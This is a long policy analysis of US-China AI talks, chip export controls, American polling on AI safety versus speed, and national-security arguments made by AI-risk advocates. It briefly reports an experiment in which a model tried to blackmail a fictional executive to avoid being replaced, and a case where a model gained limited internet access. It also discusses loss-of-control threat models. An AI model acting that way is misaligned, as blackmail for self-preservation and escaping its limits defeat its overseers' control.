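| October 2025 | Loosened: subsidiaries rule suspended | None for six months |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Loosened: H200 sales allowed | Trump and Xi agreed in May to restart talks |
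| May 2026 | Tightened, or perhaps only clarified: Chinese firms' subsidiaries abroad need licences | Dialogue and incident channel agreed in September |
| 16 November 2026 | Tightened: rented chips and five more countries | Military AI understanding on 19 November |
| 23 November 2026 | Tightened: Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities blacklisted | No new talks announced by 5 December |

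Whether chip export controls appear to help or hinder an agreement depends on the period examined after each change. Within three months, AI talks advanced after two tightenings (October 2023 and 16 November 2026) but not after any loosening. Within six months, they also advanced after the H200 decision and the May 2026 notice. This record does not establish that tightening the controls produces talks.

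The H200 decision is the best evidence for the opposite view, that easing export controls improves the atmosphere for talks. But *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reported on 19 September, days before the two governments announced the incident channel, that the licensed chips still weren't being shipped. Any help the decision gave the talks therefore came from the gesture rather than from chip deliveries.

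The US Commerce Department issued its rule on Monday 16 November, two days before Trump landed for the Shenzhen summit and three days before he met Xi. The next day, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it ran counter to the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). China's commerce ministry responded more harshly, saying the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents and threatening countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Neither ministry threatened to leave the AI dialogue.

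Xi then gave Trump a rare airport welcome, with a hug, and China's account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) quotes Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, who said Beijing blamed the new rule on divisions inside the administration and so had a reason to protect its relationship with Trump and stop the "spiral" of controls. On her reading, the tighter controls made China friendlier towards Trump, but not towards AI safety. MacCarthy had predicted on 13 November that tighter controls would probably not end the AI talks, and he was right about that summit.

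None of this shows what caused what, because a planned summit can also lead to looser or tighter controls. In 2025, Trump's officials held back new restrictions to help him get a meeting with Xi, according to Engadget's *Trump temporarily drops export controls to smooth negotiations with China*. But *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, notes that Trump often threatens or punishes Beijing over technology before such meetings.

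Other events can also affect both the controls and the talks, as the 2025 trade war and the truce that followed did. Nvidia's smuggling scandal put pressure on Commerce to act in November, regardless of what Trump hoped to achieve in Shenzhen. The table also has only 13 changes, several of them weeks apart, so we can't tell which one influenced a later meeting. Nor can we tell from the dates whether Xi would have agreed to more in Lima or Washington without the controls.

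The timing of AI talks counts against the simplest claims on each side, that chip controls automatically end diplomacy and that loosening them automatically restarts it. China has come to talks soon after new controls, and it stayed away through most of 2025 while Washington was loosening them. Better evidence would come from Beijing, which doesn't seem to have broken off AI talks over chips, even after the November rule. By contrast, it openly broke off nuclear arms control talks over Taiwan in 2024.

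## Do voters want to beat China or to slow AI down?

Most Americans want the United States to lead in AI, but when pollsters make them choose between speed and safety rules, more choose the rules, even if China might get ahead. Republican and Democratic voters both lean that way. They disagree much more about China than about AI rules, whereas their representatives in Congress largely agree about China and argue about the rules.

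### How much leading matters

The most quoted figure comes from RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025). In spring 2025, RAND asked 2,000 adults how important it was for the United States to be the world leader in AI, on a scale from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). Thirty-seven percent answered 10, and 72 percent answered 6 or more. RAND overstated this result by calling it a "resounding yes" to the idea that AI is a contest America must win, because respondents didn't have to say what they would give up to win it.

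Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey in which 3,488 adults rated the importance of American leadership in AI using words instead of numbers. Forty-three percent called it extremely or very important, 34 percent somewhat important, and 22 percent not too important or not at all important. The 43 percent is close to RAND's result, in which about 45 percent of respondents answered 9 or 10. In Pew's survey, 54 percent of Republicans called leadership extremely or very important, compared with 34 percent of Democrats. The figure was 56 percent among people over 65 and 26 percent among those under 30.

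Thirty-six percent of Pew's respondents said China was more advanced in AI than the United States, 12 percent said the United States was more advanced, and a third weren't sure. Even so, fewer than half thought it very important for the United States to lead in AI.

### Safety against speed

Several pollsters have asked people to weigh safety rules against speed. Gallup did so in 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, the successor to Eric Schmidt's AI commission. Balara (2025) reports on a December 2025 Fox News poll of registered voters. Napolitan News Service (2026) surveyed 1,000 registered voters in March, and *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes a Change Research survey of 2,702 in April.

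| Poll | Choice offered | Result | By party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or go as fast as possible with fewer rules | 80 percent for rules, 9 percent for speed | 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans for rules |
| Fox News, from Balara, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully to manage risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80 percent for care, 20 percent for speed | Majorities of both for care |
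| Napolitan News Service, March 2026 | Which is riskier: limited regulation, or strict regulation that might let countries like China lead | 43 percent limited, 33 percent strict | 48 percent of Republicans and 42 percent of Democrats say limited |
| Change Research, from Swartz, April 2026 | Stricter rules even if China might take the lead, or not | A majority for stricter rules | More Republicans for than against |

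Excluding people who were unsure, the share favoring safety was 90 percent in Gallup's survey and 57 percent in Napolitan's. Napolitan mentioned China and Gallup did not, but that can't explain the whole gap, because Fox News also mentioned China and found about 80 percent for caution. Fox asked people to choose between a careful approach and a rapid one, and few people will tell a pollster that they oppose being careful. Napolitan called the rules "strict" and asked which danger was greater. These polls differ in too many ways to show how much any one phrase matters, but safety came out ahead in all of them.

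Gallup's result is more convincing because one of its funders, the Special Competitive Studies Project, had no obvious interest in finding that people would accept slower progress. The project exists to help America compete with China.

Voters see safety and competition as compatible. In March 2025 Change Research found majority support both for stricter rules at home and for slowing China's AI development. These positions are consistent, and someone who holds both would support safety testing and chip controls, as Richard Blumenthal does.

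Questions that mention no trade-off get similar answers. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March poll of 1,397 adults, 74 percent said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, including 59 percent of Republicans and 88 percent of Democrats. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 65 percent said the government had done too little. The Washington Times (2026) reports that 57 percent of the 1,000 registered voters NBC News (2026) surveyed from 27 February to 3 March thought AI's costs outweighed its benefits, while 34 percent thought the opposite.

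But voters who want AI regulated don't necessarily want a pause. Seventy percent of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, so many may have been thinking about work rather than loss of control. The 80 percent in Gallup's poll would accept slower development in exchange for safety rules, which is a weaker position than wanting to slow AI down for its own sake.

Opinion on AI weapons seems easier to change. In the same project, Gallup found that support for the American military developing AI-enabled weapons depended on other countries developing them first. Telling people that China is racing to develop AI may therefore increase support for military AI more than it reduces support for safety rules.

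### Would voters accept a deal with China?

Americans have become friendlier towards China, though the change is mostly among Democrats. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Reverse Course on US-China Competition* (2025) reports that 53 percent of 2,148 adults surveyed in July 2025 preferred friendly cooperation and engagement with China to limiting its power, up from 40 percent a year earlier. Two thirds of Democrats preferred cooperation, compared with one third of Republicans, the widest gap since the council first asked in 2006. In 2026 the council again found that more than half of Americans favoured cooperation, including a growing number of Republicans.

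This friendliness has limits. In the 2025 survey, 58 percent called keeping America's technological edge a very important goal in relations with China, and 68 percent supported banning sales of sensitive technology to it. Montanaro (2026), in *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs, Iran*, reports similarly mixed views from a May 2026 poll, in which Americans largely saw China as an economic rival seeking global dominance but still wanted strong trade with it.

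None of these questions was about an AI agreement. The nearest recent evidence is indirect. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, report an experiment they ran in seven countries in December 2025, with 2,012 respondents in the United States. Each person chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. The researchers randomly varied whether a proposal favoured safety or innovation, whether governments or companies would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international, so they could measure how much each feature affected people's choices.

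Across all seven countries, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it favoured safety, and the preference was especially strong in the United States. International rules had an advantage of only about three points overall. Americans showed no clear preference between national and international rules, and Chinese respondents preferred national ones. It seems that an American president could sign an AI agreement without offending most voters, though it wouldn't please them much. This is a guess, because the proposals didn't name China as a partner, and American respondents might have been imagining a deal with a country such as Britain.

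### Can a different message change minds?

No published experiment seems to have tested whether presenting AI as a race with China lowers support for regulation or a treaty. The closest is GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, which surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2018. Some read a short article saying that America should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China. Others read a warning from Elon Musk that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, or a similar warning from Stephen Hawking that also appealed to the good of all humanity. A control group read no article.

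Everyone then rated their agreement with two statements. One supported more spending on military AI even if it worsened an arms race, and the other supported working hard to cooperate with China even if America gave up some advantages. People weakly agreed with both, and their agreement with one was almost unrelated to their agreement with the other (the correlation was −0.05).

The articles mostly had no effect, except that Musk's warning cut agreement with military spending by 27 percent on the researchers' measure. It did not clearly increase support for cooperation. Hawking's warning about the same danger had no measurable effect, which makes the Musk result harder to trust. The researchers estimated six effects, one for each pairing of three articles with two statements. At the usual 5 percent threshold, six independent tests would produce at least one false positive about a quarter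 of the time.

The experiment also can't show the effect of the China-competition frame by itself, because everyone, including the control group, first read that analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning. Musk is also a far more partisan figure now than he was in 2018. A better experiment would show one group a proposed AI treaty with no mention of a race, show another group the same treaty after a speech about beating China, and compare their support.

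### Does a shared rival unite the parties?

Some argue that the frame keeps AI from becoming a party issue, because Republicans and Democrats who see a common rival might work together on AI even when they agree on little else. In *Do External Threats Unite or Divide* (2021), the political scientist Rachel Myrick ran three tests of the general idea that external threats reduce partisan division, and found little support for it.

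She first analysed speeches in Congress about countries that had caused security crises for the United States. Members used to sound less partisan about such a country during a crisis, but that pattern has disappeared, and many recent crises came with more division. She then looked at the gap between Republicans' and Democrats' approval of the president. A crisis narrowed the gap by six to eight percentage points, but only briefly, while an election year widened it by about twelve.

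In her third test, in June 2019, most of the 2,500 adults taking part read a real intelligence assessment of the Chinese threat. Compared with people who read nothing, the gap between the parties in how threatening they found China was about a third as large when the report came from "nonpartisan experts" and twice as large when the same report came from the Trump administration. The administration's version made Republicans more worried about China but not Democrats. None of the reports significantly reduced the parties' dislike of each other.

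On this evidence, Trump is poorly placed to unite the country around an AI race. But Chuck Schumer gave much the same warning in 2026, so Democrats also hear it from their own side. *Us And Them* (Schwartz and Tierney, 2025) found in a series of experiments that a vivid foreign threat did not reduce polarization by itself, but did when politicians of both parties agreed about it. It also made people more willing to break norms on the use of force against China. If the AI race unites Americans in the same way, it could do so by making them more hostile to China, whose cooperation an agreement would need.

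Carothers and Sun argue in *Why Polarization Won't Stop Washington's New Bipartisan Consensus on China* that politicians' agreement on China can survive polarization. The 42–0 committee vote on chip tracking suggests that they are right about Congress. But among voters, the parties were 33 points apart on engagement with China and 20 points apart on the importance of leading in AI, compared with only nine points apart on Gallup's question about safety rules. These gaps come from different surveys, so the comparison is rough, and Quinnipiac found a larger gap on regulation. Still, voters' agreement on AI safety doesn't seem to depend on China, and bringing China into the argument might even create a new disagreement.

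Neither party has yet made AI its own issue. In the NBC survey, according to Roll Call, 20 percent of voters trusted Republicans to handle AI well, 19 percent trusted Democrats, and 33 percent said neither would be good at it. A Fox News poll in April gave Democrats 51 percent and Republicans 46 percent (Fox News, 2026). Almost everyone in the Fox poll picked a party, which makes voters look far more committed than they are. The frame may have helped keep AI from becoming a party issue, but AI is also still fairly new to politics, which may have had the same effect.

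### Are politicians following voters?

Most voters agree with members of Congress on chip controls, but Democratic leaders and their supporters have moved in opposite directions. Democrats' support for banning sales of sensitive technology to China fell from 78 percent in 2024 to 56 percent in 2025, and Schumer and Elizabeth Warren then demanded tougher controls. Republicans in Congress who oppose domestic AI regulation for fear of China are further from their voters, since 79 percent of Republicans told Gallup they would keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly.

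Politicians' backgrounds may explain part of the difference. Lundgren and Tallberg found that highly educated people with high incomes and professional or managerial jobs put less weight on safety than everyone else did. Most members of Congress fit that description, although the researchers pooled data from seven countries and did not survey legislators.

There is little sign that voters demanded an AI race with China in 2026. In the spring the pollster Dan Cassino told Roll Call that he had not seen candidates "running hard" on AI regulation and safety, and that AI was more likely to affect the midterms through energy prices. He thought talk of a race with China could rouse Republicans and make data centres easier to accept. But he said voters had heard a similar argument for paying more for energy during the war with Iran, and "by and large aren't buying that."

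The AI industry's campaigning suggests the same. When the political fund Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law, as its first target, its leaders said that laws like his would help China win. But when the fund's affiliate ran advertisements against him in the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan, they focused on his earlier job at Palantir and the company's work for the immigration agency ICE. If the fund had expected fear of China to move these voters, it would probably have made that its main message. Manhattan Democrats are not typical voters, however, and a message about China might work better in a Republican primary.

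Politicians therefore seem to have room to depart from the China-competition frame, particularly Democrats, most of whose voters already favour engagement with China. Republicans have less room, but Myrick's experiment suggests that their voters take cues from Trump on China, so he could probably persuade many of them to accept a different approach.

Polls may overstate how much room politicians have to support an AI agreement with China. People who tell a pollster that safety matters more than leading China might answer differently after a month of advertisements accusing a senator of surrendering to Beijing. Senators also have to think about donors and primary voters, who may care more about China than the average person does. The best test would be a competitive race in which one candidate defended an AI agreement with China and the other attacked it.

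## Can AI-risk advocates argue from national security without feeding a race?

AI-risk advocates can probably argue from national security without feeding a race if they stress dangers that would hurt Americans no matter who built the AI. These dangers include a system that nobody can switch off and a terrorist who uses a model to design a virus. Many advocates have argued instead that America must stay ahead of China so that it has time to be careful. Politicians in Washington have readily accepted the goal of staying ahead but have done much less to ensure caution.

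### What advocates have tried

People worried about AI risk helped shape the October 2022 chip controls. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) traces the controls partly to two groups of analysts. At the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, Chris McGuire led research that produced a 2021 recommendation for export controls. At CSET, which Jason Matheny then ran, Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan wrote reports urging tighter control of chips and chipmaking machines. All five had joined the Biden administration by 2021.

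Jacobin's *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023) calls longtermists "key players" in the decision. Longtermists give great moral weight to the distant future and so to humanity's survival, and Matheny's earlier research on existential risk fits that view. But the former officials who spoke to The Wire China mostly gave conventional reasons for the decision. They wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's H100 chip, and China's military exercises around Taiwan in August 2022 made them hurry.

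That September, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that staying "a couple of generations ahead" was no longer enough and that America needed "as large of a lead as possible". A government with that goal can never say its lead is big enough to slow down.

*The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, argues that a country well ahead in AI could "cash in" part of its lead to work on safety. It might pause for six months during a period when AI was rapidly improving itself, to check that people could still control it. A two-month lead would be too short for this. Aschenbrenner called an international safety treaty "fanciful", because each side would fear that the other was about to break it and reach superintelligence first. The essay was read well beyond AI research, and *Panda vs. Eagle*,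 a critical reply, notes that Ivanka Trump shared it online.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a similar strategy that year, which he called an "entente". As Transformer describes it, a group of democracies would build AI quickly while keeping chips from their rivals. They would then offer a share of the benefits to authoritarian countries that agreed to become democracies, and use stronger armies to confront those that refused. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei ranked the Chinese Communist Party as his greatest worry among actors that might use AI to seize power, ahead of democratic governments and AI companies. He also said he was sceptical of most international cooperation on AI.

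Anthropic continued this argument in the policy paper it published during the Beijing summit of May 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* describes the paper's two scenarios for 2028, one in which America secures its lead in computing power and another in which authoritarian governments set the rules. According to Sherwood News' *Anthropic really doesn’t want the US to help China with AI*, Anthropic wanted America to keep a lead of 12 to 24 months, partly because the leader would set safety norms. Four months later Amodei moved some way towards negotiation by calling for a coordinated slowdown, though he still wanted the chip ban.

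Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the Scale AI chief who had just run an advertisement urging Trump to win "the AI War". They opposed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. They argued that satellites would easily spot such a project and that China would probably sabotage it rather than accept permanent American dominance. They also rejected a voluntary moratorium, because armed forces want many of the dangerous capabilities and neither side could check that the other had stopped.

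"Superintelligence Strategy," published in March 2025, warned against seeking dominance in AI and proposed deterrence instead, with each power threatening to sabotage any AI project that looked like a bid for dominance. It also called for governments to keep track of advanced chips, for instance by adding location features. Two months later, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act. Other people had also suggested tracking chips, so the timing doesn't prove that the paper influenced the bill. Washington showed less interest in the paper's warning, and in July 2025 the Trump administration made dominance its official goal.

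Americans for Responsible Innovation, led by former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, has campaigned for both safety rules and chip controls, including the Chip Security Act. It based its case for the earlier GAIN AI Act on Congress's power over exports, an argument that could win votes without anyone mentioning loss of control over AI.

Carson also helped found a political group, Public First Action, with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026. The group supports chip controls, transparency rules for AI companies, and protection against AI-assisted biological weapons and cyberattacks. The effect of such money is hard to judge, because a politician who welcomes the group's help could vote for its chip policy and ignore its safety policy.

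### Five different security arguments

These campaigns have used at least five arguments, which name different threats and lead to different policies.

| Argument | Who is the threat? | Remedy | Does an agreement with China fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a lead so as to afford caution | A close Chinese rival, and America's own haste | Build quickly, hold China back, then slow down | Perhaps later, on American terms |
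| Deny China chips | The Chinese government and armed forces | Export controls and chip tracking | Only if Washington will trade the controls |
| Protect models from theft | Spies and disloyal employees | Better security at AI companies | Yes, though the remedy doesn't need one |
| Keep dangerous models from non-state actors | Terrorists and criminals | Safeguards, testing and limits on release | Yes, on narrow subjects |
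| Avoid a disaster that neither state could contain | The AI itself, whoever builds it | Testing, limits on self-improvement, slower development | Yes, and the remedy may depend on it |

People who argue for keeping a lead usually imply that China is racing and that the prize is enormous. In the simple game described earlier, those two beliefs can start a race. The argument also depends on the leader being willing to use its lead to work on safety when the time comes, and companies competing with one another may not be willing.

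In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that national self-interest favours a truce when two countries are nearly level. They imagine a ten-mile race in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish might reasonably race an opponent who has all ten miles to go, but two runners who start together would do better to call the race off.

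Aschenbrenner agrees that a close race is the most dangerous kind, but he thinks closeness would make a treaty collapse. His disagreement with Goldstein and Salib is largely about secrecy. They think the most powerful systems will need conspicuous industrial sites that the other side could watch, and they propose a joint American-Chinese laboratory at the frontier. If either country could reach superintelligence in a hidden data centre, Aschenbrenner's worry would be much harder to answer. Goldstein and Salib have since put more emphasis on coercion, proposing in 2026 to use the threat of chip controls to win a deal.

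Advocates of denying chips to China can point to a definite adversary and offer Congress something to vote for. The urgency of their case depends on how soon powerful AI will arrive. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) argues that strict controls make much less sense if superintelligence is far away, since they cost American companies sales. Its claim that AI progress had plateaued now looks wrong, but the article is right that predictions of imminent superintelligence make chip denial more attractive, though they also make racing more attractive.

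Protecting models from theft does less to feed a race, since better security at an American laboratory doesn't threaten China. It could even help an agreement, because if both countries stopped training larger models, neither would want a thief to continue developing its best one. But security can make inspection harder, and officials might respond to spying by excluding Chinese researchers. Hendrycks and colleagues expect these researchers to make up much of the staff of any top American project.

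Governments can cooperate most easily against terrorists. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995 and injured thousands. They fear that a similar group could do far worse with AI. Amodei, who has doubts about cooperation, sees a possible exception here, since "even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks." He also cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that sell custom DNA filled an order containing the genetic sequence of the 1918 flu. Requiring such companies to screen their orders would make everyone safer, and it has nothing to do with who leads in AI. A deal on models would be harder, because Chinese companies publish many of theirs for anyone to download.

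Fear of a disaster that neither state could contain discourages a race most directly, because it makes winning less valuable. Before the first atomic bomb test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at about three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials afraid of losing to China might accept a chance of ten percent or more of losing control of AI. Their remedy, in which states deter each other by threatening to attack dangerous AI projects, has risks too, since a government could mistake a commercial data centre for a bid for dominance and attack it. They suggest making data centres more transparent and agreeing in advance on how each side would respond, which would require much cooperation between the rivals.

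### Beall's two races

At the June 2025 hearing of the House Select Committee on the CCP, two advocates presented several of these arguments to an audience of China hawks. Mark Beall, who helped launch the Pentagon's AI centre and now works for the AI Policy Network, said America was in two races. He said it should win the first, which was for commercial, military and political advantage. He described the second, towards superintelligence, as "humanity against time".

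He proposed to protect American technology from China, promote it through "deregulation and acceleration", and prepare for more dangerous systems. To prepare, he wanted a classified programme to test models for loss of control and for their use as weapons. He also wanted Congress to consider "a narrow dialogue with China" if uncontrollable AI appeared imminent. America would tell Beijing that it intended to outcompete China, but the two countries might discuss guardrails on superintelligence with suitable verification.

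Beall's prepared text, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, was bolder than what he said aloud. It stated that the race to superintelligence "cannot be won – only survived", that "we may need a treaty", and that with verification "maybe there could be a deal". When he spoke, he left out all three phrases and made the dialogue conditional on danger being close. He asked his audience for much less than he had in writing, though perhaps only to save time.

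Beall's plan also has a more basic problem. The commercial race and the race to superintelligence use the same chips, laboratories and researchers, so a company that hurries to win the first also gets closer to superintelligence. To separate the two, governments would need a line that companies must not cross. When Nathaniel Moran asked where that line was, Beall answered that the danger starts when an AI system can build its own successors. America and China could in principle compete up to that point and verify that neither went past it, but a laboratory could do automated research in the same data centre that serves its customers, which would complicate verification.

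Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told the committee that winning the race was "necessary, but not sufficient" and that America also had to get safety right. He described an experiment in which his company's model tried to blackmail a fictional executive to avoid being replaced, and concluded, "We can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China." He used a fault in an American model as another reason to worry about Chinese ones. He asked for stronger export controls, more government testing and faster use of AI by federal agencies, but not for talks.

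### What the members remembered

Chairman John Moolenaar asked Beall about tracking chips, and Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, asked about espionage. Dusty Johnson told Beall, "You noted that if we lose this race, it could trigger a global crisis," and concluded, "We have got to win." Beall had actually said a crisis could follow if any nation developed superintelligence, though he added that a hostile one would be especially dangerous.

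Moran made a similar change to Clark's testimony. He agreed with Clark that winning the race was one of the most important things, but left out Clark's warning that winning would not be enough. Moran had also asked Beall for the red line that "we cannot allow the Chinese" to cross, and Beall gave an answer that applied to anyone's AI, not just China's. Moran accepted it enthusiastically, then repeated that America had to win.

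Only Seth Moulton asked about an international agreement. Beall replied that America needed to decide what it wanted on the nuclear balance, autonomous weapons and superintelligence, but time ran out before he could say how to negotiate about any of them. Jill Tokuda asked what would happen if any country, including the United States, lost control of its AI, but she had also run out of time and requested written answers.

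Some members did discuss safety. Johnson said it mattered, though he worried that it would slow progress. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, found the blackmail experiment disturbing, and Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked whether to require outside checks of high-risk systems. But most of the committee ignored diplomacy. MeriTalk's report on the hearing also left it out, quoting Beall's warning about a hostile nation but not his proposal for talks.

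One hearing of a committee devoted to the rivalry with China can't show how Congress generally reacts to security arguments, and each member had only five minutes. But Beall gave many reasons to compete and spoke only briefly about talks, so members could easily agree with him and leave the talks out.

### A deal for Trump

In *America First Meets Safety First* (2025), written two months before the hearing, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and Grace Werner centred their argument on a deal with China. They wrote that America should compete with China while cooperating with it on catastrophic risks. They accepted that export controls had slowed China down, but argued that the controls could only delay it from getting very powerful AI. If both countries will have such systems, each needs the other to handle them safely.

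They thought Trump might be well placed to negotiate because he preferred deals based on shared interests to ones based on shared values. He had also talked of AI becoming "the rabbit that gets away", which suggested some awareness that people could lose control of it. Each side could verify a deal by tracking the other's use of computing power. Their model was the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites.

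Beall, like Brundage and Werner, combined competition with cooperation, but they differed about timing and tone. Beall would consider talks once dangerous systems seemed close. Brundage and Werner wanted to begin before Beijing had mobilised its industry, because a government already committed to a race would find it harder to stop. They also wanted Washington to reassure Beijing that it would not use AI to threaten Communist Party rule. Beall instead wanted to tell Beijing that America would outcompete it militarily.

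Events have partly supported Brundage and Werner. Trump has shown little interest in changing China's political system, and his readiness to bargain made talks possible. In 2026 he agreed to an AI dialogue and an incident channel. But he has not agreed to verify how either country uses its computing power, and he opposes strong regulation at home.

### What security arguments gain

Supporters of security arguments assume that these arguments give advocates access to people in power, remain useful after a change of majority, and protect politicians from criticism for talking to Beijing.

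There is good evidence that arguing from national security gives AI-risk advocates access to policymakers. CSET's analysts went from writing about chip controls to designing them, and Beall and Clark spoke to a committee that might not have invited someone who rejected the race. But access did not always bring influence. Semafor's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship repair tour in DC* reports that in December 2025 Anthropic offered "winning the AI race" as common ground with Trump, whose administration still saw the company as a drag on American progress. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) reports that the next month Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". The administration approved the sale of hundreds of thousands of chips anyway.

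Security policies have also survived elections better than policies that politicians present only as AI safety. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day back in office but kept the government's AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 his administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The chip controls also survived, in a weaker form. The Democratic majorities in the new Congress will probably keep both chip controls and security testing, whatever they do about wider safety rules.

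The premise about political cover is plausible but harder to test. Republicans accepted Scott Bessent's talks about terrorists and criminals but attacked Bernie Sanders for his panel on humanity losing control. Bessent spoke for a Republican president, however, and Sanders was an opponent, so the choice of argument can't explain the whole difference. Bessent's example shows that officials can defend talks in security terms, but not that AI-risk advocates gave them the idea.

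### What they cost

Critics answer that listeners remember the threat from China but ignore the call for caution. The June 2025 hearing partly supports this view. Members took up the point about China but not the treaty, though several still wanted testing or other safeguards. Advocates could reply that a speaker who had never mentioned China would not have won support even for those safeguards.

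A more serious objection is that security arguments help people who want to build faster, and advocates sometimes also call for speed. Clark told the hearing that AI companies needed 50 gigawatts of power by 2027. Tarun Chhabra helped design the 2022 controls and now works for Anthropic. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he supports export controls together with faster building of American power and data centres. Aschenbrenner called for a trillion-dollar expansion, then started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. Transformer reports that the fund manages more than $1.5 billion. None of this proves bad faith, since someone who believes in the race would naturally do these things. But the policies leave less time to solve the safety problems that worried the advocates.

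Advocates can reply that companies would have demanded speed anyway. Mark Zuckerberg was citing competition with China to argue against regulation in 2018, when few politicians had heard of the risk of losing control of AI. Security powers can also slow American companies down. In June 2026 the Trump administration put export controls on Anthropic's most powerful model, which was unavailable for about two weeks (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). That month OpenAI also held back the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to *At the heart of Anthropic’s clashes with the U.S. government* (Kahn, 2026). Kahn connects Anthropic's troubles to Amodei's refusal to court Trump, so safety was probably not the only issue. Still, a government that saw AI purely as a race would have had little reason to hold back its own country's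 best models.

Security arguments may also reduce Beijing's trust. Anthropic has proposed a conditional pause, which would require leading laboratories in several countries to stop together under effective verification. A commentary published by Fudan University treats the proposal as part of a "safety narrative" that the company has built over years. Anthropic's support for chip controls gives a Chinese reader further grounds for suspicion. Chow reports that the Chinese embassy also objected in July 2026 to "negative content about China" in the defence bill. Advocates can answer that China went on to accept an AI dialogue in September, so the lost trust did not prevent modest cooperation. However, a verified pause would need much more trust than an incident channel.

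*Against Aschenbrenner* makes a deeper criticism, drawing on the political scientist Nathan Sears. Sears argued that governments failed to remove the great dangers of the twentieth century because they put the safety of the nation ahead of the safety of humanity. Such governments respond to a danger with armed force and deterrence, which tends to perpetuate the danger. On this view, Aschenbrenner was helping to create the dangerous world he claimed to describe.

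National security arguments can feed a race, but they can also support restraint when a leader believes that racing is dangerous. Cold War leaders signed arms control agreements because they thought the agreements made their own countries safer. Tegmark makes this kind of argument in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calling the entente strategy "against US national security interests". He and Amodei both appeal to security and reach nearly opposite conclusions. In another post, Tegmark describes a split among AI safety advocates, with one camp wanting to "race to superintelligence safely" because it thinks superintelligence is inevitable. Advocates who accept that premise will find it hard to argue for slowing down.

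### When security arguments are least likely to feed a race

Advocates encourage a race least when they describe a danger that both countries share. Bessent could present talks about terrorists as protection for Americans, and Amodei, who generally distrusts cooperation, makes an exception for biological weapons. The 2024 promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons also addressed a shared danger. But an argument can easily stop being about a shared danger. At the hearing, as soon as Beall added that a hostile nation would be especially dangerous, Johnson could take this as a warning about losing to China.

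Asking American companies to accept the same limits as Chinese ones also helps. China's state broadcaster demanded equal limits in September 2026, and without them Beijing can dismiss American safety proposals as attempts to hold China back. The restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models that summer showed that Washington could restrain its own companies. They are weaker evidence that Beijing would do the same, since it agreed to talk but has not offered any limits in return.

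Advocates should also include the agreement in what they ask of Congress, rather than mention it only in a closing remark that members may forget. A chip bill could do this with a waiver like the one in the 1974 trade law. Presidents used that waiver for three communist countries, but the idea hasn't been tested in any recent chip law.

Anyone who still argues for a lead should say how large it needs to be and when America would use it. Aschenbrenner gave a six-month delay as an example, and Amodei's call for a coordinated slowdown suggests he thinks the time to use it has come. But there is no clear case of a government or company using a lead over China to take a long pause. OpenAI paused training its most capable models in September 2026 after one of them gained limited access to the internet, but the pause lasted only eleven days.
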